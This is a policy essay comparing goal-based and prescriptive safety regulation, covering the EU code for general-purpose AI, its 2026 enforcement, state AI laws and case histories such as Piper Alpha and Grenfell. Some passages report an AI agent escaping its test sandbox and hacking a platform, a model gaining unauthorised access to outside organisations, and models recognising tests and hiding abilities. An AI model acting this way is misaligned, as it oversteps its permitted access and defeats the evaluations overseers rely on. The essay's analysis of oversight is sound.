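Measure 9.3 is the easiest to check. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach "not later than five days" after learning that its model was involved, so an inspector only has to compare two dates. Measure 4.1 is harder to check because two developers could set different limits on acceptable biological risk, and the AI Office would have to judge whether each had justified its limit and left a large enough safety margin.

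Developers must run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. In Britain, a method normally needs a record of use to count as good practice, but a method with a long record may already be out of date for the most advanced models.

Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* criticized the third draft for using the word "appropriate" 107 times in its safety section, which it argued gave the AI Office too much power. In the article's example, 100 copies of a model try to plan a nuclear fusion device and order the parts. It asks whether the developer should pause training if six succeed, or only if 60 do. The final text defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This definition rules out measures that serve another purpose, but it does not help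 a developer decide how many successes should lead to a pause.

### What signing earns

A signatory can show that it complies with the AI Act by showing that it follows the code. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance would give them. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

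Signing the code does not give a provider immunity, and the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Providers may rely on the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for such standards, although some commentators also apply the term to the code.

A provider that does not sign the code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. Meta must do this for all its duties, and xAI for those on transparency and copyright. The legal test is whether the provider complies with the Act, so in principle a non-signatory may do less than the code requires.

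The code may still become the benchmark for compliance in practice. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects them to have signed the code or to comply "with its three chapters another way". A duty to match the chapters would be closer to Queensland's duty to follow a code or do something equivalent than to the wording of the Act.

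### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply.

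The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), they went to more than 30 providers. Some requests were about safety and others were about copyright and transparency.

Two incidents that summer had made the safety questions urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office judged that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesperson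 said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that many of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, and the OpenAI agent was still being tested. The code is clearer on this point because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

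In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The code already covers this problem, because its examples of what developers should report include a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to read.

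By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month. Both companies had signed the full code, so signing has not prevented close scrutiny. No decision yet shows how much weight the Commission will give a signatory's claim that it followed the code.

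### A framework for choosing how specific to be

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, offer a way to decide how detailed each requirement should be. They place requirements on a spectrum from broad principles to specific rules, and ask four questions to find the most specific wording that is justified:

1. How well do people understand the risks?
2. Is it clear which behaviour would reduce them?
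3. How important is legal certainty?
4. How closely do the companies' incentives match the public interest?

They then ask whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should fill in the detail. The answer depends on who has the expertise, how often the requirement will need updating, how hard it is to update, whose incentives match the public interest, and whether the body that delegates the work can oversee the one that does it.

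Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine practices that the British government had listed in 2023. The table compares their verdicts with the EU chapter published a year later.

| Practice | Verdict in 2024 | EU safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Abstract | Developers set their own risk tiers |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | Sets standards of rigour but names no test |
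| Reporting and sharing information | Quite specific | Lists what to report and sets deadlines |
| Security controls | Intermediate | Lists measures but accepts equivalents |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software, less so for flaws in models | Requires secure channels for security issues |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Rather specific | Outside the chapter's scope |
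| Research on AI risks | Abstract, but more specific on access for outside researchers | Requires free model access for some outside evaluators |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract | Suggests safeguards without requiring any one of them |
| Controls and audits of training data | Abstract | Suggests data filtering and lists checks for tampering |

Markus Anderljung co-wrote the paper and is also named as a drafter in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), so the close resemblance is not independent confirmation.

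The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding rules as good practice emerges. This assumes, among other things, that regulators can judge a company's safety measures more easily than they can design them. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, but admit that this could support either principles or rules, because a company might interpret a principle to suit itself or follow a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose.

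The EU chapter's security list includes sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running models. In 2026, OpenAI's agent got out of its testing environment, so an inspector who had only confirmed that a sandbox existed would have learned little about whether it would hold. This is some evidence for the paper's caution about detailed rules. But if the Commission finds that sandboxes keep failing in the same few ways, it could reasonably add specific requirements to prevent those failures.

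Regulators applying broad principles also need to be able to check what companies tell them. The drafters of the EU chapter wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people implementing the whole Act. In November 2026 three civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still depended on companies' own declarations. The letter, also signed by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, called for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

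### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a company's own promises enforceable. It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

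New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version first passed would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition was a goal in the sense used for British law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

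| | EU code and AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the safety plan | The AI Office can challenge its adequacy | The state enforces the duty to publish and follow it | As in California, with a new state oversight office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

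Both state laws are management-based. They suit a field without settled methods, because each company can revise its plan without waiting for legislators. But a company with a vague plan can comply more easily than one with precise commitments. Publication partly offsets this, since customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the plans, and a company that weakens its own must publish its reasons.

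The EU can also impose much larger fines than California. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

Developers can largely prepare for the EU code and California's law at the same time. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU chapter and also on California's law. The EU code may influence safety plans outside Europe, even though no American regulator has approved it.

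### Naming particular tests in a code

A code would be much easier to enforce if it specified which tests developers must run. For example, it could require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on a specific benchmark of biological knowledge. Every developer would run the same test, and the AI Office could compare the results.

Benchmarks quickly become saturated: the best models all score so highly that their scores no longer show which is better. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was new in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a score of 97.6% in September 2026. FrontierMath does not measure danger, but it shows how fast a difficult test can lose its value. The drafters of the EU chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, so a test named in it could become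 useless before the first review.

Saturation could also create a loophole. The EU chapter relaxes some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one already judged safe. To show this, a developer relies partly on the new model scoring no higher on relevant benchmarks. If both models score close to 100%, the comparison cannot show whether the new one is more capable. The chapter reduces this risk by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, which a fixed list could not guarantee.

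Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment test.

Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without misbehaving. If the trials represented normal use, this would support a claim of about 1 failure in 1,000. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, and always behaved well when it did, only the other 120 would be informative, and they would support a claim of only about 1 in 40. The developer would need evidence that suspecting a test doesn't change the model's behaviour before relying on all 3,000 results. A well-known benchmark named in a code would probably be especially easy for a model to recognise.

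The best reply to these objections is that a code can require a process for choosing tests instead of naming the tests itself. The EU chapter already does much of this. Developers must show that their results apply outside the test, try to prevent models from hiding their abilities, and include open-ended testing that might reveal something unexpected. They must also update their reports if new developments "materially undermine the external validity" of earlier evaluations.

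A stricter code could require a developer to stop using any test on which its models score close to the maximum, keep some test questions secret, and measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. These duties would remain useful as benchmarks were replaced, and an inspector could check compliance from the developer's records.

The main objection to this reply is that a developer could comply with every step and still choose tests that its model was likely to pass. Outside evaluators reduce this risk if they have enough access and time. The chapter treats at least 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but Inference Magazine doubted that evaluators could find the full range of a model's dangerous abilities that quickly.

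The AI Office could add a short list of minimum tests in guidance, which it can change faster than the code. The drafters recommended continuing guidance of this kind but did not propose such a list. Developers would still have to choose further tests, and the results on the shared tests would help the AI Office notice a company whose own tests were too easy.

### The debate in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the EU code. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill to create them. A parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September 2026.

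In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham expects these principles to come before any British bill.

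An approved code needs a legal duty to support it, so the duty has to come first. The 1974 Act supplies one for warehouse vehicles, but it was not designed to control what strangers do with a model after its release. Using it to regulate help with cyber attacks or biological weapons would extend it far beyond its purpose. Britain could publish a voluntary code for general-purpose models at any time, but it would probably need new legislation before a court could hold a failure to follow that code against a developer in the way section 17 allows.

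## The arguments for detailed rules and for goals

A government drafting a law on machine learning has to decide how much to prescribe and how much to leave to firms. Engineers, lawyers and economists have argued about this choice for decades, mostly in relation to older technologies. Many of their arguments depend on how much regulators and firms know and how fast practice changes, and machine learning affects both.

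### Three arguments for goals

Penny and colleagues base their case for goals on three weaknesses of prescriptive rules. One is that rules move responsibility for safety from the firm to the regulator. A firm meets its legal duty by taking the actions the rules list, so if an accident still happens, people blame the rules and whoever wrote them.

A firm that thinks its duty ended when it passed a test has little reason to look for later failures. This is a serious problem for machine learning because a detector's failures appear in the supplier's logs and on the owner's premises long before a regulator hears of them.

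Goals can also blur responsibility. Decker reports that accountability is sometimes called the "Achilles heel" of goal-based regulation, because regulators may rely on the judgement of firms and their hired experts, and those experts may not be legally responsible for their advice. With only a goal to meet, a warehouse owner might rely on the supplier's assurances, and the supplier on those of the company that trained the original model. A rule that specified who must test the vehicle would prevent some of this reliance. In British law, a firm that follows a code is still bound by the general duty, so the objection that rules blur responsibility is stronger against rules that replace a duty than against rules that add to it.

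Another weakness of detailed rules is that they are based on past experience, so in an innovative industry they can be unsuitable or even create new dangers. Penny and colleagues argue that the innovator is better placed than the regulator to make a new design safe. Aviation's software standard, for example, requires a kind of traceability that ML components cannot provide. If the law allowed no alternative to that standard, a manufacturer might have to replace a good learned detector with a worse conventional one.

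Some past experience is still useful. Testing a detector on people who also appear in its training data is a well-understood mistake, and a rule against it imposes little burden. Innovators in machine learning also know less about their own products than most engineers do, because they cannot predict every error a model will make.

A firm that knows more than the regulator may not use its knowledge to protect the public. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, assume that firms can generally find ways to reduce harm more easily than governments. But they point out that firms lack the motivation to pay for this work or to reveal what they know.

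The third weakness of rules is that they go out of date. They record the best methods at the time of writing and may eventually stop firms from adopting better ones. Of the three arguments, this one applies most strongly to machine learning, where a rule that required a particular training method could be obsolete within a year or two.

How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it covers. For example, a requirement for a separate device that stops a vehicle before it hits someone stays useful when the machine learning model changes. Firms may also end up using the same methods when regulation sets only goals and leaves the methods to them. Decker cites the legal scholar Julia Black, who describes this as a "compliance paradox". It can happen because the regulator accepts only certain practices, or because firms treat guidelines as rules.

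### The arguments for rules

Decker sets out several advantages of rules, without favouring either approach overall. The main one is certainty. A firm that knows exactly what the law requires is more willing to invest in equipment or enter a new market. A vague goal can lead cautious firms to avoid useful technology, or to spend far more on precautions than the risk justifies. The history of SW01, the air traffic software rule, supports this argument, because providers who agreed with its goals still needed tables of points to know how much evidence was enough.

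Precise wording does not guarantee certainty, which Decker notes depends on whether regulators and firms understand the words in the same way. The specimen warehouse code asks for 2,995 "independent, representative" encounters. A statistician would know what that means, but a warehouse owner might think it was enough for one colleague to walk past the vehicle 2,995 times.

Rules are also easier to check, because an inspector only has to find out whether the firm followed them. That is a considerable advantage when few people have the skills to assess a safety case for an ML component. But a precise rule usually prohibits some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct. For example, a rule might require at least 10,000 training images of people. A supplier that adapted an excellent existing model with 2,000 new images would break the rule, while one that took 10,000 pictures of the same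 20 people would comply.

Rules limit officials' discretion, which leaves less room for bias. Decker identifies hindsight bias as one danger, in which people judge a past decision by what they learned later. After a robot hits a kneeling worker, it seems obvious that the developers should have tested the robot with kneeling people, even if they had hundreds of postures to consider. A code that listed the postures to test would partly protect the developers from this kind of judgement. But some researchers think that rules only hide discretion, because an official with many rules can choose which ones to enforce.

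Small firms may need detailed rules more than large ones do. Decker describes concerns that small firms do too little or too much when they have only a goal, and that an industry of consultants emerges to advise them. A typical warehouse owner buys a detector instead of developing one, and probably employs nobody who could design a statistical test for it. But long rule books can also put small firms at a disadvantage, because large competitors can pay lawyers to find ways around the rules.

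Another argument for detailed rules is that penalties after an accident may not deter a company enough, because it cannot pay more than it owns. If a supplier with £5 million in assets sells software that could cause £50 million of harm, it can lose at most a tenth of that sum. Some of the researchers Decker cites therefore prefer prescriptive rules for rare but catastrophic risks, so that regulators can act before an accident. But this is an argument for early checks, which goal-based regimes can also require, as aviation authorities do when an airline proposes its own method.

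### How many users make a code worthwhile

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of rules and standards. In this debate a "standard" is an open-ended legal test, such as a duty to drive prudently, not a technical document. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out in advance what people should do. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what the law requires of them, and a court or inspector must then apply it to what they did.

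The same reasoning applies to a code for machine learning. Writing the code costs more than stating a goal, but each firm that uses it saves money. A code is therefore cheaper overall if

number of firms > extra cost of writing the code ÷ saving per firm.

In an invented example, a code costs £2 million to write and £50,000 for each firm to apply, including the regulator's checks. A goal costs £200,000 to write, but each firm needs £250,000 to make and defend its own safety case. The code costs £1.8 million more to write and saves £200,000 per firm, so the two approaches cost the same for nine firms.

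| Number of firms | Total cost with a code | Total cost with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £2.25 million | £1.45 million |
| 9 | £2.45 million | £2.45 million |
| 50 | £4.5 million | £12.7 million |

On these figures, a code for warehouse vehicles would easily be worthwhile because so many firms could use it. The case would be less clear for the most advanced general-purpose models. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, a range that includes the break-even point. Those companies' real costs would be very different, but their small number is one reason to be cautious about writing detailed rules for them.

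### What happens when the code needs rewriting

Machine learning changes quickly, so the code might need a new edition every two years. Over ten years, five editions would cost £10 million if each cost as much as the first. The effect on the break-even point depends on how much work the firms have to repeat:

| Work that firms do over ten years | Code | Goal | Code is cheaper with |
|---|---|---|---|
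| They comply once under either approach | £10 million + £50,000 per firm | £0.2 million + £250,000 per firm | More than 49 firms |
| They apply every new edition, but would need only one safety case under the goal | £10 million + £250,000 per firm | £0.2 million + £250,000 per firm | No number of firms |
| They apply every new edition, and would need a new safety case every two years under the goal | £10 million + £250,000 per firm | £0.2 million + £1.25 million per firm | 10 or more firms |

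Why the code is revised therefore matters more than how often. When new detectors fail in new ways, a firm working to a goal would have to revise its safety case too, so the code keeps most of its advantage. But the firm could carry on as before if the code was revised only because it named a software tool that developers no longer use. Drafters could avoid many revisions of this kind by keeping such details in a separate guide.

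### What the cost model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the code and the goal make people equally safe, so it omits the cost of accidents. With 50 firms and one edition, the code saves £8.2 million. In 2003 HSE valued each death prevented at about £1.34 million, and at that value seven extra deaths under the code would outweigh the saving.

Those deaths could happen if a gap in the code led all 50 firms to overlook the same danger. Fifty separate safety cases would probably have different gaps. But without a code, some firms might analyse their risks badly, so the code could save lives. It could also save lives because, as Kaplow argues, people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires. The omitted cost could therefore favour either approach, and it could easily be larger than the costs in the model.

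The model also treats every firm as typical. A firm with an unusual design might find the code expensive or impossible to follow, and if it abandoned the design, the public would lose the benefits.

### The conditions that favour each type

Coglianese and Lazer also look for the approach that meets a given objective at the lowest cost, but they add management-based regulation as a third option. Their choice depends on whether the regulator can measure results cheaply and on how uniform the regulated industry is. They count an industry as uniform only if most firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable.

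| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are expensive to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Similar firms with stable technology | Prescriptive rules or goals | Prescriptive rules |
| Varied firms or changing technology | Goals | Management-based regulation |

They use "goal" to mean a required level of performance, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, which is more specific than a British general duty. They expect this approach to cost less than prescriptive rules in most cases where a regulator can measure performance, because each firm can choose the cheapest way to comply.

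Different parts of a warehouse vehicle suit different kinds of regulation. Its detector changes often, but a tester can measure how many people it misses, so a performance goal suits it. The laser scanner that stops the vehicle in an emergency uses more stable technology, so a prescriptive rule can work. General-purpose models vary widely, change quickly and can cause harms that are difficult to measure, so they meet the conditions for management-based regulation.

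American food safety rules show how that approach works. A meat processor must:

1. identify what could contaminate the food at each stage of production
2. find the points in the process where it can control those hazards
3. set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature
4. monitor the limits and keep records
5. correct the cause whenever a limit is breached, and keep any affected food off the market.

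The processor does not need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can review the plan and the records. A warehouse could use the same procedure for its vehicles. It might identify dirty lenses as a hazard, set a limit on how blurred a test image may be, check each camera daily, and withdraw any vehicle that fails the check.

Compulsory planning can also reveal improvements that would benefit both the firm and the public. Coglianese and Lazer explain that a firm may never look for these if it expects the search to cost more than it would gain, but may find several once the law requires it to look.

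But a good plan does not guarantee good results. A regulator that cannot measure results has to judge the firm's management instead, and people disagree about what good management is. Some laws do not even require firms to carry out their plans, such as the Massachusetts law that makes heavy users of toxic chemicals plan how to use less.

### Coglianese and Crum on regulating AI

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that management-based regulation should be the main approach to AI. It compares fixed rules to guardrails, which keep vehicles on a known road, and argues that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for regulators to predict its path. It compares management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom of movement but needs somebody to keep hold of it.

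One of their examples is a ban on using race as a variable in an AI system. The ban might not prevent discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from related information, such as where people live. It could even make discrimination worse if it stopped developers from checking how their system treated different groups.

Coglianese and Crum would instead require firms to document what each system is for, identify how it could fail or cause harm, and monitor and correct it in use. Regulators could inspect the records, and outside auditors could review the plans. The requirements would be stricter for systems that could do more damage, or whose design or training data had already caused problems.

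They accept some fixed requirements. For example, an AI-assisted braking system should still pass the same test as any other braking system. They also suggest that when someone asks for self-harm instructions, a rule could require chatbots to respond in a set way, such as by giving details of a crisis line.

Coglianese and Crum's argument is stronger for general-purpose models than for most of the machines HSE regulates. The person-detector in a warehouse vehicle, for example, is more like the brakes than a chatbot, because it has one job that a tester can measure. The argument also applies less to approved codes than to binding rules, since firms may depart from a code.

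Their evidence that management-based regulation reduces harm comes from air pollution and food safety, not AI. They suggest that an outside review might have led to more night-time testing before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. This is speculation, since a reviewer could also have approved the original plan.

### Different assumptions about firms and regulators

Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, attribute the disagreement to different "worldviews", the assumptions and expectations that lead people to prefer goals or rules. They ask whether these worldviews are purely subjective or evidence could support one over the other. They reach no firm conclusion but suggest how to look for evidence. They argue that goal-based regulation brings its benefits if the worldview behind it is correct, and has pitfalls if it is not.

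Penny and colleagues' claim that the innovator is best placed to make a design safe is an assumption of this kind. It will appeal to someone who has mainly worked with careful, well-funded engineering companies, but an inspector who has spent years visiting firms that cut corners may find it naive.

Researchers could test part of this claim for machine learning. They could give 20 firms copies of a person-detector with ten known faults, ask half the firms to write their own safety case and the other half to follow a code, and count the faults each firm finds.

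The results might not settle the argument. If every firm with a code found six faults, while half of those with only a goal found nine and the other half found two, the code would have the better average, 6 faults to 5.5. Some people would still prefer the goal because it produced the best work, and others would prefer the code because it prevented the worst.

### Whether an approved code combines the advantages

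Supporters of approved codes can claim that the codes avoid the choice between detailed rules and goals. The goal stays in the law, so a firm with a new design can still comply by meeting it directly, and other firms can look to the code to see what is enough to comply.

The invented figures from the cost model show the potential benefit. Writing the goal and the code costs £2.2 million. If 45 of 50 firms follow the code, they spend £2.25 million between them, and the five that use their own methods spend £1.25 million. The total is £5.7 million, compared with £12.7 million for a goal alone. A compulsory code would cost £4.5 million, but the five firms would have to give up their methods.

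One objection is that a code becomes a rule in practice because firms are afraid to depart from it. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 lets engineers omit a recommended technique if they justify the decision and agree it with an assessor. *Using a goal based approach to improve the IEC 61508-3 software* nevertheless describes the software part as "in practice a prescriptive standard".

A firm may have good financial reasons to follow the code even if its own method is equally safe. If its method would save £100,000 but carried a 10% chance of a legal dispute costing £2 million, the expected cost of the dispute would be £200,000, twice the saving.

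A regulator can reduce the risk that a code becomes too rigid by giving an early opinion on alternative methods and publishing the methods it accepts. Some conformity is harmless, because many firms have no better method to offer. The number of firms that depart from a code does not show whether it is too rigid, since firms might all follow it because it is good or because they are afraid not to. Asking firms which methods they considered and rejected, and why, would be more useful.

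Another objection is that established companies will write the code to suit themselves. They have the most experience and can afford to send people to meetings. If they all use laser scanners, they might draft a clause that requires them, and a competitor with an equally good radar system would then have to justify its design to every customer.

But industry can have just as much influence without a code. Decker warns that when a goal is vague, companies and trade associations may supply their own interpretation, and the regulator may come to depend on it. They can interpret the goal without public consultation, whereas HSE must consult on a code and get a minister's consent. Drafters can also limit the advantage of established companies by specifying what a device must do, such as stop the vehicle before it touches a person, instead of naming the technology. And if lobbying weakens a code,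 Lord Dyson's judgment in *Baker v Quantum* suggests that following the code may not protect an employer.

The last objection is that firms follow a code instead of thinking for themselves. Decker describes a "tick-box" mindset in which firms lose sight of the purpose of the rules. This is a particular danger with machine learning, where codes are likely to have gaps. An owner whose vehicle has passed all the tests may not notice that a new shelving layout hides people until they are 2 metres away.

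However, firms don't necessarily think harder when they have only a goal. Decker cites behavioural research suggesting that people tend to be overconfident about how well they comply and to use rules of thumb instead of working through the consequences. A team can also copy another company's safety case as thoughtlessly as it can follow a code. Using a code for routine questions could give a firm's few experts more time to study what is unusual about its site.

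A code can also require owners to think, for example by making them review their risks whenever the layout changes. An inspector could check whether an owner had thought about the risks by asking about something the code does not cover, such as what the vehicle does when a pallet hides half of a person.

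## What happened where goals, rules and approved guidance were used

Several governments have replaced detailed safety rules with goals, often after a disaster. Their experience is the main practical evidence on how the two approaches work, but it is hard to interpret. A country that has just had its worst accident in decades will probably have fewer deaths in the next decade even if its reforms achieve nothing. Reforms also tend to change several things at once, such as the regulator, its budget and its powers.

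### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a British oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that Britain replace its detailed offshore rules with goals. His model was Norway, which had made the same change after the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating accommodation rig, capsized in 1980.

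The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), the National Academies report that sorts rules by means and ends, describes the regime that followed. The operator of each installation must write a safety case, get HSE to accept it, consult its workers about it and review it at least every five years. Britain calls this regime goal-setting, but the report classes it as management-based. An operator breaches the safety-case regulations by failing to analyse the risks or carry out the plan, not merely by having an accident.

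Detailed guidance remained in use after the reform. Regulations require operators to provide a safe means of evacuation, and an approved code explains how. In most cases the code calls for enclosed motor lifeboats with places for 150% of the people on board, unless the operator can justify another standard.

Britain has not had another disaster on this scale on an offshore installation, but that is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds. British offshore oil production began in 1975, and one such disaster occurred in the first 13 years. HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation by late 1995. If disasters had continued at a rate of one every 13 years, the chance of having none in the 31 years since then would be about 9%. However, one accident is a poor guide to the underlying rate. If the true rate was one every 40 years, the chance of having none would be 46% even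 if safety had not improved.

Leaks are more frequent, so they provide more evidence. HSE counted 61 serious leaks of oil and gas in 2008/09, the fewest since it took over offshore safety, but 85 the following year. Norway's regulator combines leaks, fires and other incidents into an index of major accident risk, and estimated in the 2010s that the risk had halved in a decade. By then Norway had been regulating by goals for many years, so the switch to goals is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

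Critics doubt that an accepted safety case shows much about conditions on the platform. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations, all with accepted safety cases, and found poorly maintained equipment on many of them. Hopkins (2005), in *New Strategies for Safety Regulators*, argues that routine audits soon become box-ticking. When an auditor asks whether a company has identified its hazards, the answer is yes, but investigations of major accidents have found that companies had identified many hazards and missed the crucial one. Hopkins would have auditors ask how good the company's method of finding hazards is, which takes much more skill.

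The United States kept detailed offshore rules for longer. Many observers thought they were working well until April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil. Investigators criticised the rules for dealing with individual risks one at a time and overlooking how equipment and people interact. The government then required operators to set up safety management systems, but kept hundreds of detailed rules. The two countries still enforced their rules very differently in the mid-2010s:

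| | Britain, 2015 | United States, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore installations | About 320 | More than 2,000 |
| Regulator's staff | About 125 in HSE's offshore division | About 120 inspectors |
| Typical inspection | An announced visit by specialists, lasting two or three days | A short visit, sometimes unannounced |
| Formal notices issued | 35 | 2,400 |

British inspectors and investigators found more than 750 compliance problems in 2015 but settled most without issuing a notice, so the last row shows how the regulators worked rather than which industry was safer.

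Any improvement after these disasters could have had causes other than goal-based regulation. Before Piper Alpha, the British department that promoted oil production also regulated its safety. An American agency had a similar conflict of interest before Deepwater Horizon. Both governments later separated the two jobs. Many drilling companies also work in several countries, so a company may have had a safety management system before American law required one. Regulators, companies and a union official told the Transportation Research Board that the North Sea reforms had reduced the risk of major accidents, but acknowledged that this was hard to measure.

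### Approved Document B and Grenfell Tower

English building law states its fire safety requirements as goals. For example, external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire". The government publishes Approved Document B as guidance on how to meet these requirements. Under the Building Act 1984, a builder who departs from the guidance is not automatically liable, but a court may treat the departure as evidence of a breach and compliance as evidence against one. Approved Document B therefore has a weaker legal effect than an approved code under the 1974 Act and resembles a code under Australia's model law.

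On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread to the cladding and killed 72 people. Contractors had recently clad the building in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2019, that the walls did not meet the legal requirement.

The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that many people in the industry treated Approved Document B as a definitive statement of the law. They asked whether a product matched the guidance, but not whether the finished wall would resist fire. The guidance therefore worked like a prescriptive rule, even though the law let designers choose another method and following the guidance did not guarantee compliance.

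The guidance was also defective. It allowed some external panels with a rating called Class 0, which was based on small tests that did not show how a complete wall would burn. In 2001, government-funded researchers tested a wall with polyethylene-cored panels at full scale and it burned violently, but the government neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. In 2013, a coroner who had investigated an earlier fatal fire in a London tower block asked for a review of Approved Document B. The government had still not completed one when Grenfell Tower burned.

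Poor guidance was only one of the causes. The inquiry found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products performed in fires. The architect, the contractors, the fire engineer and the local authority's building inspectors also failed to do their jobs properly. A clear ban on combustible cladding might have prevented the disaster despite these failures, because a designer could have applied it without understanding fire engineering. In 2018 the government introduced such a ban for the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall.

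The inquiry wanted each section of the guidance to warn readers that following it would not necessarily satisfy the law. It also recommended that the guidance "should be drafted conservatively", so that a building that followed it would very probably comply. RIBA, the architects' professional body, supports this. A warning alone would probably achieve little, because designers are busy and clients want certainty. People will rely on the guidance anyway, and conservative drafting is meant to make that safe.

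The government accepted all the recommendations addressed to it. By 25 February 2026 it had completed 12 of 61, a total that includes some from the inquiry's first report, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026). It expected to close 70% by the end of the year, which meant completing about 31 more in ten months. In January 2026 it moved the Building Safety Regulator out of HSE as a step towards a single regulator for construction.

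Progress on the guidance itself has been slower. The regulator appointed six experts in July 2025 to help with a wider review of building guidance. The government had expected to consult on changes to Approved Document B that autumn, but postponed the consultation to summer 2026, nine years after the fire, to allow more discussion with the industry and give ministers more time to consider the proposals.

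Repairs have also taken years. By the end of 2025, owners and developers had finished work on 1,475 buildings with unsafe cladding and started on another 693. Approved Document B did not cause every defect in these buildings, but a mistake can spread this far when a whole industry uses the same products and guidance.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

Before 1991, New Zealand's building codes were so long and complex that inspectors chose which provisions to enforce, according to Decker. A 1986 review found that the codes were expensive to follow and left builders little room to use cheaper methods. A new Act replaced them with broad objectives for health, safety and the environment. Builders could have either the local authority or a private company certify their work.

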